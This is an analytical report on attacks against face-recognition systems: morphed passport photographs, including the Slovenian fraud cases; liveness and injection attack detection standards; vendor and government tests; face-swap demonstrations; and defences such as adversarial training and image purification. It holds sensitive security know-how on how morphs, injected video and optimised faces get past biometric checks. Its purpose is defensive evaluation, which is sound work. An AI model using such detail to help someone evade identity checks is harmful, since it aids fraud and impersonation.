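The white paper *Facial morphing* (2019) describes an early case from 2013, in which German federal police found a British passport with a morph laminated over the original photograph. In September 2018, activists announced that they had put a morph into a German passport application, which avoided the need to alter a finished document. According to a presentation at a conference of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, the morph contained the face of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

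The best-documented criminal cases come from Slovenia and seem to have begun in 2020, when officials caught several passengers from one flight. The travellers had passed through automated gates, but a Polish border guard stopped one of them, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. Each traveller had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros and wanted to claim refugee status in Canada.

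NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022) records answers about the cases that Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry gave at a conference. The crime group started with its customers and then looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them. Investigators confirmed that all the photographs were morphs and identified both the owners and the users of the passports. They also read the fingerprints stored in two of the passports and found that they matched the Slovenian owners' fingerprints. The match helped to prosecute an owner, and it means that a fingerprint check at the gate should have exposed the user.

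Nobody knows how common such passports are. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that more than 1,000 have been found in Europe but does not explain the count. Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* describes a poll at a 2020 NIST conference in which 61% of respondents said their country or organisation had detected between one and ten morphs in five years, and 15% said more than 500. Several respondents may have come from the same agency, so their answers can't be added up to give a total. Counts of detected cases also leave out the morphs that nobody caught.

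Records other than passports are also at risk. Australia lets travellers apply for an electronic visa with a phone app. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince, an official at the Australian Department of Home Affairs, shows applications in which different travellers' features seem to have been placed on the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. He suspects morphing software but says he cannot be certain. Such pictures would matter more under the British proposal described earlier, in which gates would compare foreign visitors with the photographs in their travel authorisations.

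### Whether people notice a morph

A morph of two celebrities looks odd at once because viewers recognise both. Passport staff nearly always know neither person in a morph, so they see just another stranger.

David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde described an experiment in which untrained observers compared photographs of a fraudster with morphs that contained 50% of his face. They accepted just over two thirds as matches, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. The Australian passport officials mentioned earlier accepted 14% of photographs that showed a different person. The tasks and viewers differed, but the gap suggests how much a morph can help an impostor.

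Telling the observers about morphs improved their performance by only 10%. Biometric Update does not say whether this means percentage points, but even if it does, they would have accepted more than half of the morphs. Robertson recommends choosing border staff with a natural talent for matching unfamiliar faces, since other studies found no advantage from professional experience.

A larger study, the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, did find differences between professions. Its 572 participants included border guards, case handlers, document examiners at three levels of seniority, face comparison experts and students. They judged whether a document photograph was genuine or a morph.

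| Group | Correct with a trusted live photograph beside it |
|---|---|
| Border guards | 64.7% |
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% |

Participants were less accurate when they saw only the document photograph. Even the experts scored slightly below 75%, and guessing would give 50% if half the photographs were morphs.

These percentages combine missed morphs with false suspicions. If border guards were equally accurate on both kinds of photograph, they would wrongly suspect about 35 of every 100 honest travellers, which would be unworkable at an airport. Una Kelly criticised a similar survey presented at the 2022 conference on other grounds, saying that error rates would probably be higher if people knew that only a tiny fraction of the images were morphs.

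### What detection software catches and what it costs

Single-image detection looks for traces of blending in the suspect photograph alone. Differential detection compares that photograph with a second one known to be genuine, such as a picture taken at the gate. A morph may have no visible flaws and still differ from the live face in ways software can measure.

Single-image detectors have improved greatly since 2020, but mainly on familiar morphs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna detector that missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection, but the university had also developed the method used to make them. NIST reported in August 2025 that detectors still perform worse on unfamiliar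 morphs.

| Kind of detector | Condition | Morphs caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image, 2020 | Most detectors and collections | Less than 12% | 1% |
| Single-image, 2025 | Best cases, trained on the morphing software used | Up to 100% | 1% |
| Single-image, 2025 | Unfamiliar morphing software | Can be well below 40% | Not stated |
| Differential, 2020 | Best detector, six collections | At least 84% | 10% |
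| Differential, 2025 | Best cases, various morphing software | 72–90% | Not stated |
| Differential, 2026 | One leading detector | About 72% | 1% |

An attacker can choose recent or private software, so the result on unfamiliar morphs is more relevant to a passport office than the 100% figure. Differential detectors perform more consistently because most build on face recognition and compare identities instead of searching for the marks of a particular program. A caseworker handling a postal application has no live picture to compare with the submitted photograph, but for a renewal, the office can use earlier passport photographs if they are genuine.

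A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to every honest applicant. If *q* is the share of morphs among the applications, *d* the share of morphs caught and *e* the share of genuine photographs flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

q d / (q d + (1 − q) e)

The next table applies the 2026 rates, 72% and 1%, to 10,000 photographs a day. The real share of morphs is unknown, so the shares in the table are invented.

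| Share of morphs | Morphs caught | Morphs missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72 | 28 | 99 | 42% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 7 | About 3 | 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 1 on average | Fewer than 1 on average | 100 | 0.7% |

If morphs are rare, investigators will spend nearly all their time on honest people, and may start to dismiss the alarms. Ngan suggests running the best detectors in the background for now and checking afterwards whether the flagged photographs were morphs. This would also give agencies a first estimate of how many morphs they receive.

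A morph detector's false alarms add to a gate's ordinary rejections. If face recognition turns away 5% of honest travellers and an independent morph detector another 1%, about 6% will need an officer. Ngan and Grother mention that an operator could compensate by relaxing the face recognition threshold, though this would let through more impostors with ordinary stolen passports. They also suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photographs themselves.

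After an alarm, an officer can take a new, high-quality photograph of the traveller. An honest traveller's score against the passport should usually go up. In the calculation above, a perfect live picture could not score above 0.71 against an evenly blended morph of two unrelated people. A score that stays low on a recently issued passport is therefore suspicious, although surgery, injury or ageing can also cause one. Ngan and Grother advise officers to compare scars, moles and ears as well, and to check fingerprints if the passport contains them.

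A passport office can also search its database with the submitted picture. When someone renews a passport, an unaltered photograph should match their earlier ones with very high scores. A morph tends to score lower, and may match two people if both have held passports.

### Which photo rules remove which threat

Germany banned morphs in 2020. Such a ban lets officials reject a morphed photograph but does not help them detect one. Rules on who takes the picture and how it reaches the office are more effective because they prevent applicants from submitting their own files.

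Since May 2025, German offices have required digital photographs, taken either at the office or by a registered photographer who sends them over a secure connection. Norway and Sweden already took applicants' photographs live in 2022, while Finland was introducing pictures signed and sent by the photo studio, according to *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022).

The European Union's Entry/Exit System began operating in October 2025. Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, which established it, requires border authorities to take the traveller's facial image live, and allows the picture from the passport chip only in exceptional cases. This protects the border record but not the passport. Suppose two people from outside the EU share a morphed passport. The first can still register with it, since his face matches the morph. When the second arrives, the system compares his face with the live picture of the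 first, and the comparison should fail.

The system would not have stopped the Slovenian scheme, because it registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU and the customers were travelling as Slovenian citizens.

| Rule | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on morphs | Any doubt about whether they are allowed | Morphs that nobody notices |
| No printed photographs | Printing and scanning as a way to hide traces | Morphs submitted as digital files |
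| Photographer sends the picture directly | Replacement of the picture on the way to the office | Dishonest or deceived photographers |
| Secured photo booth | Pictures from the applicant's own computer | A screen or mask held up to the camera |
| Official takes the picture in person | Morphs and optimised image files | Disguises, lookalikes and dishonest staff |
| Live picture in the Entry/Exit System | Later use of a registered passport by a second visitor | The first use, and passports of EU citizens |

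In-person capture removes the largest part of the threat, because ordinary morphs and optimised images both depend on submitting a file. An applicant could still wear makeup designed to match an accomplice, but he would have to deceive an official in person, and there is limited evidence that real makeup can achieve impersonation. The requirement mainly burdens applicants who live far from an office. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising trained and vetted photographers at places such as post offices and town halls.

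These rules on new photographs do not affect passports already in circulation. If passports are valid for ten years and a country issues them at a steady rate, half of those valid on the day a new rule starts will still be valid five years later. A gate that skips morph detection for countries with live capture should therefore also check the date of issue.

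## Testing the whole check: liveness detection, injected video and staff

An attacker who fools the matcher may still fail any other step of the check. A bank that opens accounts remotely may reject blurred pictures, test whether the video comes from a real camera on an ordinary phone, and look for signs of a living person. After the software compares the face with the identity document, an employee may look at both as well.

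### How an 85% success rate shrinks

*Flux-Guard* and Adv-TGD each fooled matchers about 86% of the time on average. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts with images that fool the bank's matcher 85% of the time. The other pass rates in this example are invented.

| Step | Share that passes, of the attempts that reach it | Attempts left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 90% | 900 |
| Device check | 50% | 450 |
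| Liveness detection | 40% | 180 |
| Matcher | 85% | 153 |
| Employee | 60% | 92 |

Only about 9% of the attempts succeed. If qᵢ is the share that passes step *i* among the attempts that got past every earlier step, the success rate of the whole attack is

J = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This formula is exact, but testers rarely have the rates it needs. They usually test the matcher and the liveness detector on different sets of images, so they don't know how the matcher performs on images that get past the detector. As with software and human viewers, separately measured rates only set limits on the joint rate. For these five steps, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, so the 9% from multiplying the separate rates would be only a rough guide.

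Passing one step can make a fake more or less likely to pass another. A sharp, well-lit fake may do well at every step, which raises the rate of passing the whole check. A stronger alteration may fool the matcher more often but also leave more traces for the liveness detector. Failures can also cluster by attacker, for instance if the bank always rejects one person's device.

An assessor can avoid guessing by sending the same attacks through the whole check. A live system stops at the first failure, so the operator should provide a test mode that runs every step and records each result.

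Few published attacks have been tested against even three steps of an identity check. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), Cao, Zhu and colleagues tested images against a liveness model, a quality check and a matcher. Five versions of older noise attacks fooled the liveness model every time, but their overall success rates ranged from 1% to 47% because the noise damaged the faces so badly that many images failed the quality check or no longer matched.

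Cao and colleagues' own attack uses a printed photograph of the target under altered lighting. In the best physical conditions, it fooled the liveness model 96% of the time and had an overall success rate of 88%. They describe the 88% as success against the complete system, but they also define it as a share of the images that had already passed the first two steps. If they calculated it that way, the rate for the complete system would be at most 0.96 × 0.88, or 84%.

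The matcher is correct in this attack, because the photograph does show the target. The attacker only has to pass off paper as a living person, and commercial products were much better at preventing that. Of 500 photographs taken under various lighting conditions, 10.6% fooled one company's liveness detection and 3.2% fooled another's. The researchers couldn't adapt the lighting to these products, so a determined attacker might do better.

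### Presentation attacks, injection attacks and their standards

Presentation attacks happen in front of the camera and injection attacks happen behind it, so they require different evidence to detect. A presentation attack detector looks for the edge of a sheet of paper, the glow of a screen or the texture of silicone. An injection attack detector mainly has to determine whether the pictures came from the camera, though it can also look for signs of a generated face.

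Vendors often sell both as "liveness", which can hide a gap. Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium told a conference that vendors disagree about which parts of the route from camera to decision they are responsible for (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). Some regard the data as outside their scope once their app has processed it, so an operator has to ask who protects each part.

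Attackers can turn to injection when systems detect presentation attacks well. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* quotes a laboratory director as saying that good liveness detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say presentation attacks are mostly manual and small in scale, whereas someone who can inject one false image can inject many. They add that border systems resist presentation attacks relatively well but increasingly depend on digital transmission, which could expose them to injection.

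ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, defines two error rates:

- APCER = attacks that the detector misses / all attacks
- BPCER = genuine presentations that it flags / all genuine presentations

As with the matcher's two errors, lowering one raises the other. The standard sets no pass mark, as the vendor Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* points out, so a buyer can't tell from "tested to ISO 30107" how many attacks a product missed.

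Europe has a technical specification for detecting injection attacks, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), known as CEN/TS 18099. Under the British edition, BSI's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the laboratory tests genuine users as well as injected images, but does not test presentation attacks or evaluate cryptographic protections. A product could therefore meet the specification and still accept a rubber mask. The planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European text. In June 2026, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* listed it as a working draft whose comment period had closed. ISO has also approved work on a standard for testing deepfake detectors, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*.

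| Document | What laboratories test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Presentation attack detection | In use |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Injection attack detection | Published in November 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Injection attack detection | Not final in October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26655 | Detection of biometric deepfakes | Approved work item |

Adversarial makeup doesn't fit neatly into any of these tests. ISO's definition of a presentation attack covers human characteristics presented to interfere with a system's policy, so makeup designed to fool a matcher should count. But the wearer is alive, has a real face and moves naturally, so a detector built to find paper, screens and masks probably has little to detect. An altered image file, by contrast, has to be delivered to the system, and a detector may recognise how it was delivered even if the face looks perfect.

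### Independent tests

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes NIST's test of 82 presentation attack detectors from 45 developers. All were passive, meaning that they analysed a picture or video without asking the person to do anything. NIST ran them on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still pictures, with separate tasks for impersonation and for dodging, which NIST calls evasion.

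The table gives the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed when it flagged 1% of genuine pictures. Both tasks used the same attack pictures for these four types.

| Attack | Missed in the impersonation task | Missed in the dodging task |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, with edges and hands cropped out | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
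| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

The best algorithms caught nearly all photographs and screens, partly because the edge of the paper or the hands holding it were visible in the image. Every algorithm made more errors when the researchers zoomed in. The result for silicone masks comes from only 207 pictures, so even a detector that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of up to 1.4%, at 95% confidence.

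Different developers did best on different attacks, so no product achieved all the results in a column. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small share of the algorithms performed notably well. Averaging the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack. An operator who buys one product should therefore expect it to do worse than the table shows on at least some attacks.

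NIST kept the undisclosed attacks secret so that developers couldn't tune their products to them. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether type 4 involves makeup. The best algorithm had to flag 20% of genuine pictures to catch 99% of these attacks in the impersonation task. The test is three years old and left out injection attacks, detectors with special sensors, and active detectors, which ask people to do something such as turn their head.

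The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested active as well as passive liveness systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Three of the six active systems but only one of the twelve passive systems met the minimum requirement for catching attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The department published the results under aliases, but some vendors have identified themselves.

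| System | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds (software only) |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds (whole transaction) |
| Unnamed, active | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

The unnamed system missed no attacks but rejected slightly more honest people than the 5% the department allows. In an earlier trial by the same department, Idemia's liveness detection caught every attack, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. A perfect result in one test doesn't guarantee another, as the company may since have entered a different product, or the attacks may have become harder.

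The rally's other two parts tested the matcher and the document check. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, on the median matching system, impostors who were demographically similar to the target produced 11 times as many false matches as other impostors. Only seven of 16 systems had acceptable false match rates for these impostors. An attacker can gain this advantage by choosing a stolen identity whose owner is demographically similar to him, without altering his face.

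The document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of the seven systems met the target for rejecting false documents, and none was robust. If a bank accepts a forged document with the attacker's own photograph on it, his unaltered face will match the photograph, and he will pass the liveness test because he is a live person in front of the camera. A matcher that resists adversarial faces would therefore add little to that bank's security.

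### Tests that vendors commission

Vendors also pay laboratories to attack their products, and the published results are almost always perfect. In October 2026 Idemia Public Security announced that the Australian laboratory BixeLab had made 900 injection attempts against its web capture software and that none had succeeded. The software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine transactions, or 0.67%, according to Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. The software met Level 2 ("Substantial") of CEN/TS 18099.

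If the 900 attempts were independent, the true success rate of such attacks would be at most about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But BixeLab used ten kinds of attack, including deepfakes, face swaps and morphs. If it made 90 attempts of each kind, the true success rate for any one kind could be as high as 3.3%. The error rate for honest users is also uncertain, because two errors in 300 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 2.4%.

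Biometric Update names only five of the ten kinds of attack, and none of the five is a face optimised against a matcher. The software may still block injected video of such a face if it checks where the video comes from. If it relies on visible signs of a face swap, it could miss a lightly altered portrait, which may not show them.

iProov, another vendor, makes a similar claim in iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness*. Its product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of laboratory testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of honest users. The company does not say there how many attempts the laboratory made, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit.

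A third vendor, Incode, published some failures. SocialProof Security attacked its identity check more than 110 times with 13 kinds of attack, according to Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*. No attack got through the mobile app. In the browser version, injection attacks succeeded repeatedly until Incode fixed the weaknesses, and none succeeded in the retest. An average of about eight attempts per kind of attack is enough to find a large weakness but too few to measure a small one. Eight failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%.

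A product can also pass a laboratory test while rejecting many genuine users. According to Paravision, the laboratory iBeta requires a product to miss no attacks but often allows it to reject up to 15% of genuine users, and publishes only that the product passed. Paravision did well in the government trial and has an interest in presenting that trial as the better guide, but its description of the pass mark shows why a buyer should ask both how often a product misses attacks and how often it rejects genuine users.

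Vendors choose which product to submit, can fix it before a retest and do not have to announce a failure. Fewer than a dozen had announced independent tests against the European specification by October 2026. Their perfect results therefore probably come from the better products on the market. The government trial, in which one passive system in twelve was adequate, gives a more realistic picture of what an operator might already have installed.

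### Two demonstrations with opposite results

In 2026 the security companies ESET and Kaspersky each showed what happens when AI changes a face before software compares it. eGospodarka.pl's *Czy można ukraść rysy twarzy?* (2026) describes ESET's demonstration, which took place at a busy railway station in London. The Romanian newspaper Curierul Național reports that Kaspersky used portrait photographs.

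| | ESET | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the face | Live swap with the actor Tom Cruise's face | AI ageing or rejuvenation |
| Where it entered | The station's video feed, with the operators' consent | Image files |
| Recognition software | Police-grade watchlist software | A widely used open-source library |
| Result | No alert | All ten altered faces still matched |

Before the swap, the station's system had picked ESET's analyst out of the crowd and alerted the guards by radio. Afterwards it raised no alarm. This shows that a watchlist system can't find someone whose face never reaches it, and that the software had no effective defence against a manipulated feed. It doesn't show that a passer-by could do the same, because the analyst had permission to access the video. The matcher correctly found no match with the analyst, because the pictures it received were of Tom Cruise's face.

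The Kaspersky demonstration shows that a large visible change doesn't necessarily defeat a matcher. According to Curierul Național, many of the altered portraits looked like someone else to human viewers, but the software linked all ten to the right person. Ten successes are too few to establish a low error rate, since the software could still miss up to 26% of such faces. The report doesn't give the match threshold, and with a lenient one the software might also have matched some of the portraits to strangers.

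Like the ageing tools, BoundStyle makes people look older or younger, but it selects the changes that lower the similarity score most. As far as the newspaper describes them, the ageing tools did not search for a face that would fool the matcher. The Kaspersky result is therefore evidence about ordinary AI editing and provides little evidence about optimised faces. It suggests that a consumer ageing app probably won't help someone evade recognition.

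ESET's analyst also tested a bank, whose remote identity check accepted an AI-generated face. The bank then opened a working account for a person who didn't exist. The liveness detection and the document check both failed. The matcher may have worked as intended, because a fictional applicant has no real face to compare with. The bank has since responded to the weakness.

### Recorded fraud

The clearest recorded fraud of this kind used a face swap. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric defenses put to the test with faster AI face-swap model*, someone combined a live swap with a stolen identity, passed a check of US driver records and a document check, and transferred a property worth $75,000. The company Proof estimates that a convincing live swap costs about thirty cents a minute to run. An attacker with access to such a tool has little reason to learn to optimise a face against an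 unknown matcher.

Vendors report many more attempts. Group-IB counted about 33 injection attempts a day at a single financial institution, or roughly 12,000 a year, and iProov reports that face-swap attacks rose by 300%. Both companies sell defences, and their counts include failed attempts but leave out any successes that nobody noticed. In the survey by Cao and colleagues, half of 40 industry workers said customers had already reported attacks with visible alterations. The researchers recruited participants anonymously online and didn't verify any incidents, so this is only weak evidence that crude attacks occur in practice.

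None of these accounts describes a fraud that used an optimised adversarial face. The property fraud involved a face swap, and the Slovenian passports contained morphs. In earlier sections, the successful attacks with optimised faces were all experiments or demonstrations.

This absence is weak evidence that criminals don't use them. A successful impersonation leaves a record that looks like an ordinary match, and a successful dodge at a watchlist camera may leave no record at all. Even if a bank discovers the fraud, investigators may label the picture a deepfake without testing whether someone had optimised it. If investigators had a 1% chance of recognising each such fraud, there would still be a 37% chance that they had recognised none after 100 frauds.

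Investigators could run suspicious pictures through several matchers to help distinguish optimised images from photographs of the target. A photograph of the target should score highly on all of them, whereas an optimised image may score highly on one and poorly on others. This would miss some optimised images, because some can fool several matchers, but it would allow fraud records to list these attacks as a separate category, which they now seem to lack.

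### When staff add protection

Whether an employee helps depends less on how carefully he looks than on which cases reach him and what he sees. Suppose that a passport gate wrongly accepts 20 of 100 impostors and sends the other 80 to an officer. The officer makes as many mistakes as the Australian passport officials in the study mentioned earlier, who accepted 14% of photographs of the wrong person. If his errors are independent of the gate's, the result depends on the procedure:

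| Procedure | Impostors who get through |
|---|---|
| The gate alone decides | 20 of 100 |
| The officer decides on those the gate rejects | 31 of 100 |
| The officer decides on everyone | 14 of 100 |
| Both the gate and the officer must accept | 3 of 100 |

An officer who sees only the travellers rejected by the gate can't stop an impostor it has accepted, and he gives rejected impostors a second chance to get through. An officer still has to check the rejected travellers because some of them are honest. Requiring both the gate and the officer to accept each traveller would protect best against impostors, but honest travellers rejected by the gate would have no way through.

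More checks also refer more honest users to staff, as with morph detection at a gate. A rushed employee who approves most of these cases because most are honest can undo much of the software's benefit. Staff can catch impostors the software accepted only if the operator also sends them some accepted cases. Reviewing a random tenth of accepted cases would stop fewer than one in ten of those impostors, so it is mainly useful for discovering that an attack is under way.

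Staff help most when they can see something that the software can't. A guard beside a door will notice a visitor holding a phone up to the camera, even if the picture on it would fool the liveness detector. The guard also sees the visitor's real face when someone manipulates the video. In ESET's demonstration, the analyst walked through the station looking like himself, so a guard who knew his face could have stopped him. But the guards normally waited for a radio message, and none came because the feed had been manipulated.

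An employee who reviews remote applications sees only the injected video that the software receives, and the face in a good swap can turn and blink on request. He can still compare the face with the photograph on the document, which would expose a generated man's face that the software has matched to a woman's record. He is much less likely to notice a swap that shows the right person, or a portrait with slight optimised changes. A telephone call to a number the bank already holds, or a visit to a branch, would give him information that the attacker doesn't control.

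Cao and colleagues say that most real access control systems are unattended. With no staff watching, it doesn't matter whether a face looks natural, and the software alone has to stop even a crude print.

An assessor should test staff with the same attacks used on the software, during normal shifts and with the operator's consent. The assessor should record which attacks staff catch and how often staff admit an impostor whom the software had correctly rejected. A test of the software alone would miss these admissions because it would count the impostor as rejected.

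## Choosing defences and testing them again

An operator whose matcher accepts altered faces can retrain it, clean each picture before comparing it, reject pictures that look edited, or limit what outsiders learn from the service. Each defence stops some attacks and misses others, and several also reject honest users, so the operator has to test again after installing one.

### Training on altered faces

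Adversarial training means attacking a model while it is still learning and correcting its mistakes on the attack images. StyleAT, the defence that Shapira and colleagues published together with BoundStyle, applies this to an existing recognition model. One training step uses 32 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person:

1. BoundStyle edits one photograph in each pair, for instance by changing the apparent age.
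2. Projected gradient descent adds noise to the edited picture, changing each pixel by up to 24 of its 255 levels.
3. The program calculates a loss for the unaltered photographs (clean), one for the edited ones (semantic) and one for the edited ones with noise (pixel).
4. It adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of the three losses, and the next step attacks the adjusted model.

Each loss compares a photograph *a* with another photograph *p* of the same person and a photograph *n* of someone else:

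loss = max(0, s(n, a) − s(p, a) + μ)

For *n*, the program picks the other person in the batch whose picture the model scores as most similar to *a*. Suppose the margin μ is 0.20, and an aged picture of Anna scores 0.45 against another photograph of her and 0.40 against Clara's. The loss is 0.15. It falls to zero once Anna's photograph scores at least 0.20 higher than Clara's, so the model can't reduce it by giving everyone high scores.

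The clean loss protects accuracy on ordinary photographs. The pixel loss counters the hidden noise that DiffPrivate seems to add. For ResNet, the weights are 0.45 for the semantic loss, 0.35 for the clean loss and 0.20 for the pixel loss. For RepVGG, they are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

Training needs a fast attack because it runs the attack so many times. Eight passes through 52,269 pairs require about 418,000 attack images. On eight graphics processors, making them would take about 48 days with DiffPrivate and five with full-strength BoundStyle. These are rough estimates, based on speeds that Shapira and colleagues measured on a different processor.

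StyleAT therefore runs BoundStyle for three steps instead of 30. Three steps reduce the accuracy of the undefended ResNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 99.1% to 51.2%, which is about four fifths of the drop caused by 30 steps, which reduce it to 39.5%. Training took four days, after a one-time preparation that took about nine processor-days.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

In the hardest test, the attacker can inspect the retrained model and optimise against it. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each model still matched at the strongest setting of each attack. Defence through occlusion attack (DOA) is an older method that trains a model on faces with adversarial patches. Its developers meant it to counter attacks such as printed eyeglass frames.

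| Attack | Model and collection | Undefended | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | ResNet, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
| BoundStyle | RepVGG, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 40.5% | 34.5% | 54.3% |
| BoundStyle | ResNet, VGG-Face | 34.6% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| BoundStyle | RepVGG, VGG-Face | 32.0% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| DiffPrivate | ResNet, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% |
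| DiffPrivate | RepVGG, Labeled Faces in the Wild | 38.0% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
| DiffPrivate | ResNet, VGG-Face | 17.4% | 16.1% | 18.1% |
| DiffPrivate | RepVGG, VGG-Face | 17.4% | 21.3% | 20.6% |

StyleAT gains 11 to 14 points on Labeled Faces in the Wild but very little on VGG-Face. ResNet's improvement against BoundStyle on VGG-Face, from 34.6% to 35.3%, is one more face out of 156. Patch training makes the models worse against BoundStyle in all four cases, though it usually helps against DiffPrivate. A patch covers a small area with a strong pattern, so training on patches prepares a model poorly for ageing that changes the whole face.

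StyleAT looks far more effective when the attacker doesn't know about it and makes the images using the original model. RepVGG then matches 88.9% of DiffPrivate's strongest images from Labeled Faces in the Wild, up from 38.0% without StyleAT. When the attacker knows about the defence, RepVGG matches 50.0%, so about three quarters of the gain disappears.

The paper's introduction gives maximum gains of 28.6 points over BoundStyle and 46.3 over DiffPrivate, while its results section gives 33.3 and 50.9. The rise from 38.0% to 88.9% is 50.9 points, which matches the results section.

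Some of that gain may come simply from changing the model. By the rough estimate earlier, another undefended model would still match about 72% of DiffPrivate's images on this collection. A useful control would be to train the same model for just as long on unaltered photographs only.

Shapira and colleagues describe DiffPrivate as an attack that StyleAT had not encountered in training. StyleAT was not trained on DiffPrivate's images, but the researchers added the pixel loss after finding signs of hidden noise in them. An attack that did not influence the design would be a stricter test.

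The experiments also cover only dodging, so they don't show whether a model that has learned to overlook age or the width of a face accepts more impostors, which the operator of a passport gate needs to know. A higher match rate isn't always an improvement. At BoundStyle's strongest setting, people recognised only a third of the faces, and a gate perhaps shouldn't accept a face that an officer would take for someone else. StyleAT is a setback for people who edit their photographs to avoid recognition, because the retrained models recognise more of them.

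### Cleaning the picture first

Purification leaves the matcher alone and tries to remove the attack from the picture. DiffPure first mixes the picture *x* with random noise *z*:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

A diffusion model then removes the noise and produces a clean image. If *a* is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 grey levels. This is enough to mask a hidden pattern of two levels but not the shape of the face.

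In the filter tests described earlier, DiffPure helped against DiffPrivate but did slight harm against BoundStyle. This is probably because a face that BoundStyle has aged already looks plausible, so the diffusion model is unlikely to make it younger. Redrawing the face may also lose details that the matcher needs.

Those results are for an attacker who ignores the purifier. To attack through it, testers often use a shortcut called BPDA, which calculates each alteration as if the purifier returned every picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that the shortcut works for blur and JPEG compression, which hardly change a picture, but much less well for diffusion purifiers, which change even unaltered pictures. A tester who relies on it may therefore judge a defence strong only because the attack was weak. *FlowPure* (2025) states that researchers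 have frequently overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

A defence can score far lower when it is tested again with a different attack. The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). In *TARO* (2026), a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% on the same collection against DiffBreak, an attack designed to get past such purifiers. *TARO* promotes a competing purifier and tested only 64 pictures at a time. Neither result concerns faces, but DiffBreak resembles BoundStyle in making broad, smooth changes instead of adding grain.

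Purifiers can harm honest users too. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that diffusion purifiers lower accuracy on pictures that differ slightly from their training data, especially in colour. A kiosk with yellowish lamps might produce such pictures every day. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a compromise in which the system purifies only pictures that a detector has flagged. This spares most honest users, but an attacker who gets past the detector also avoids the purifier.

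### Rejecting edited pictures

A perfect detector of synthetic images would flag the pictures that BoundStyle and DiffPrivate produce. But it would only establish that someone edited the picture, and the system would still have to decide whose face it shows.

Many edits are harmless. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 selfies, of which 1,500 have a beauty filter and ten come from attackers. A perfect detector of edits would flag 1,510 pictures, and more than 99% of the people it flagged would be honest. The bank could ask them all for a new selfie taken in its own app, but it would lose many customers if it rejected them outright. A passport office has an easier job because it can forbid edited photographs.

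Shapira and colleagues point out that real detectors often fail on pictures from generators they weren't trained on, and that an attacker who can inspect a detector can evade it. They recommend a stronger matcher, with detection as an additional layer.

### Limiting what the service reveals

The attack by Kim and colleagues generates a different person's face that the matcher accepts as the target, and it works best when the matcher returns its scores. It needs about 5,050 comparisons for the first target, so a limit of 1,000 comparisons a day would delay it by less than a week. A vendor could also look for accounts that keep comparing new photographs with the same 100 faces.

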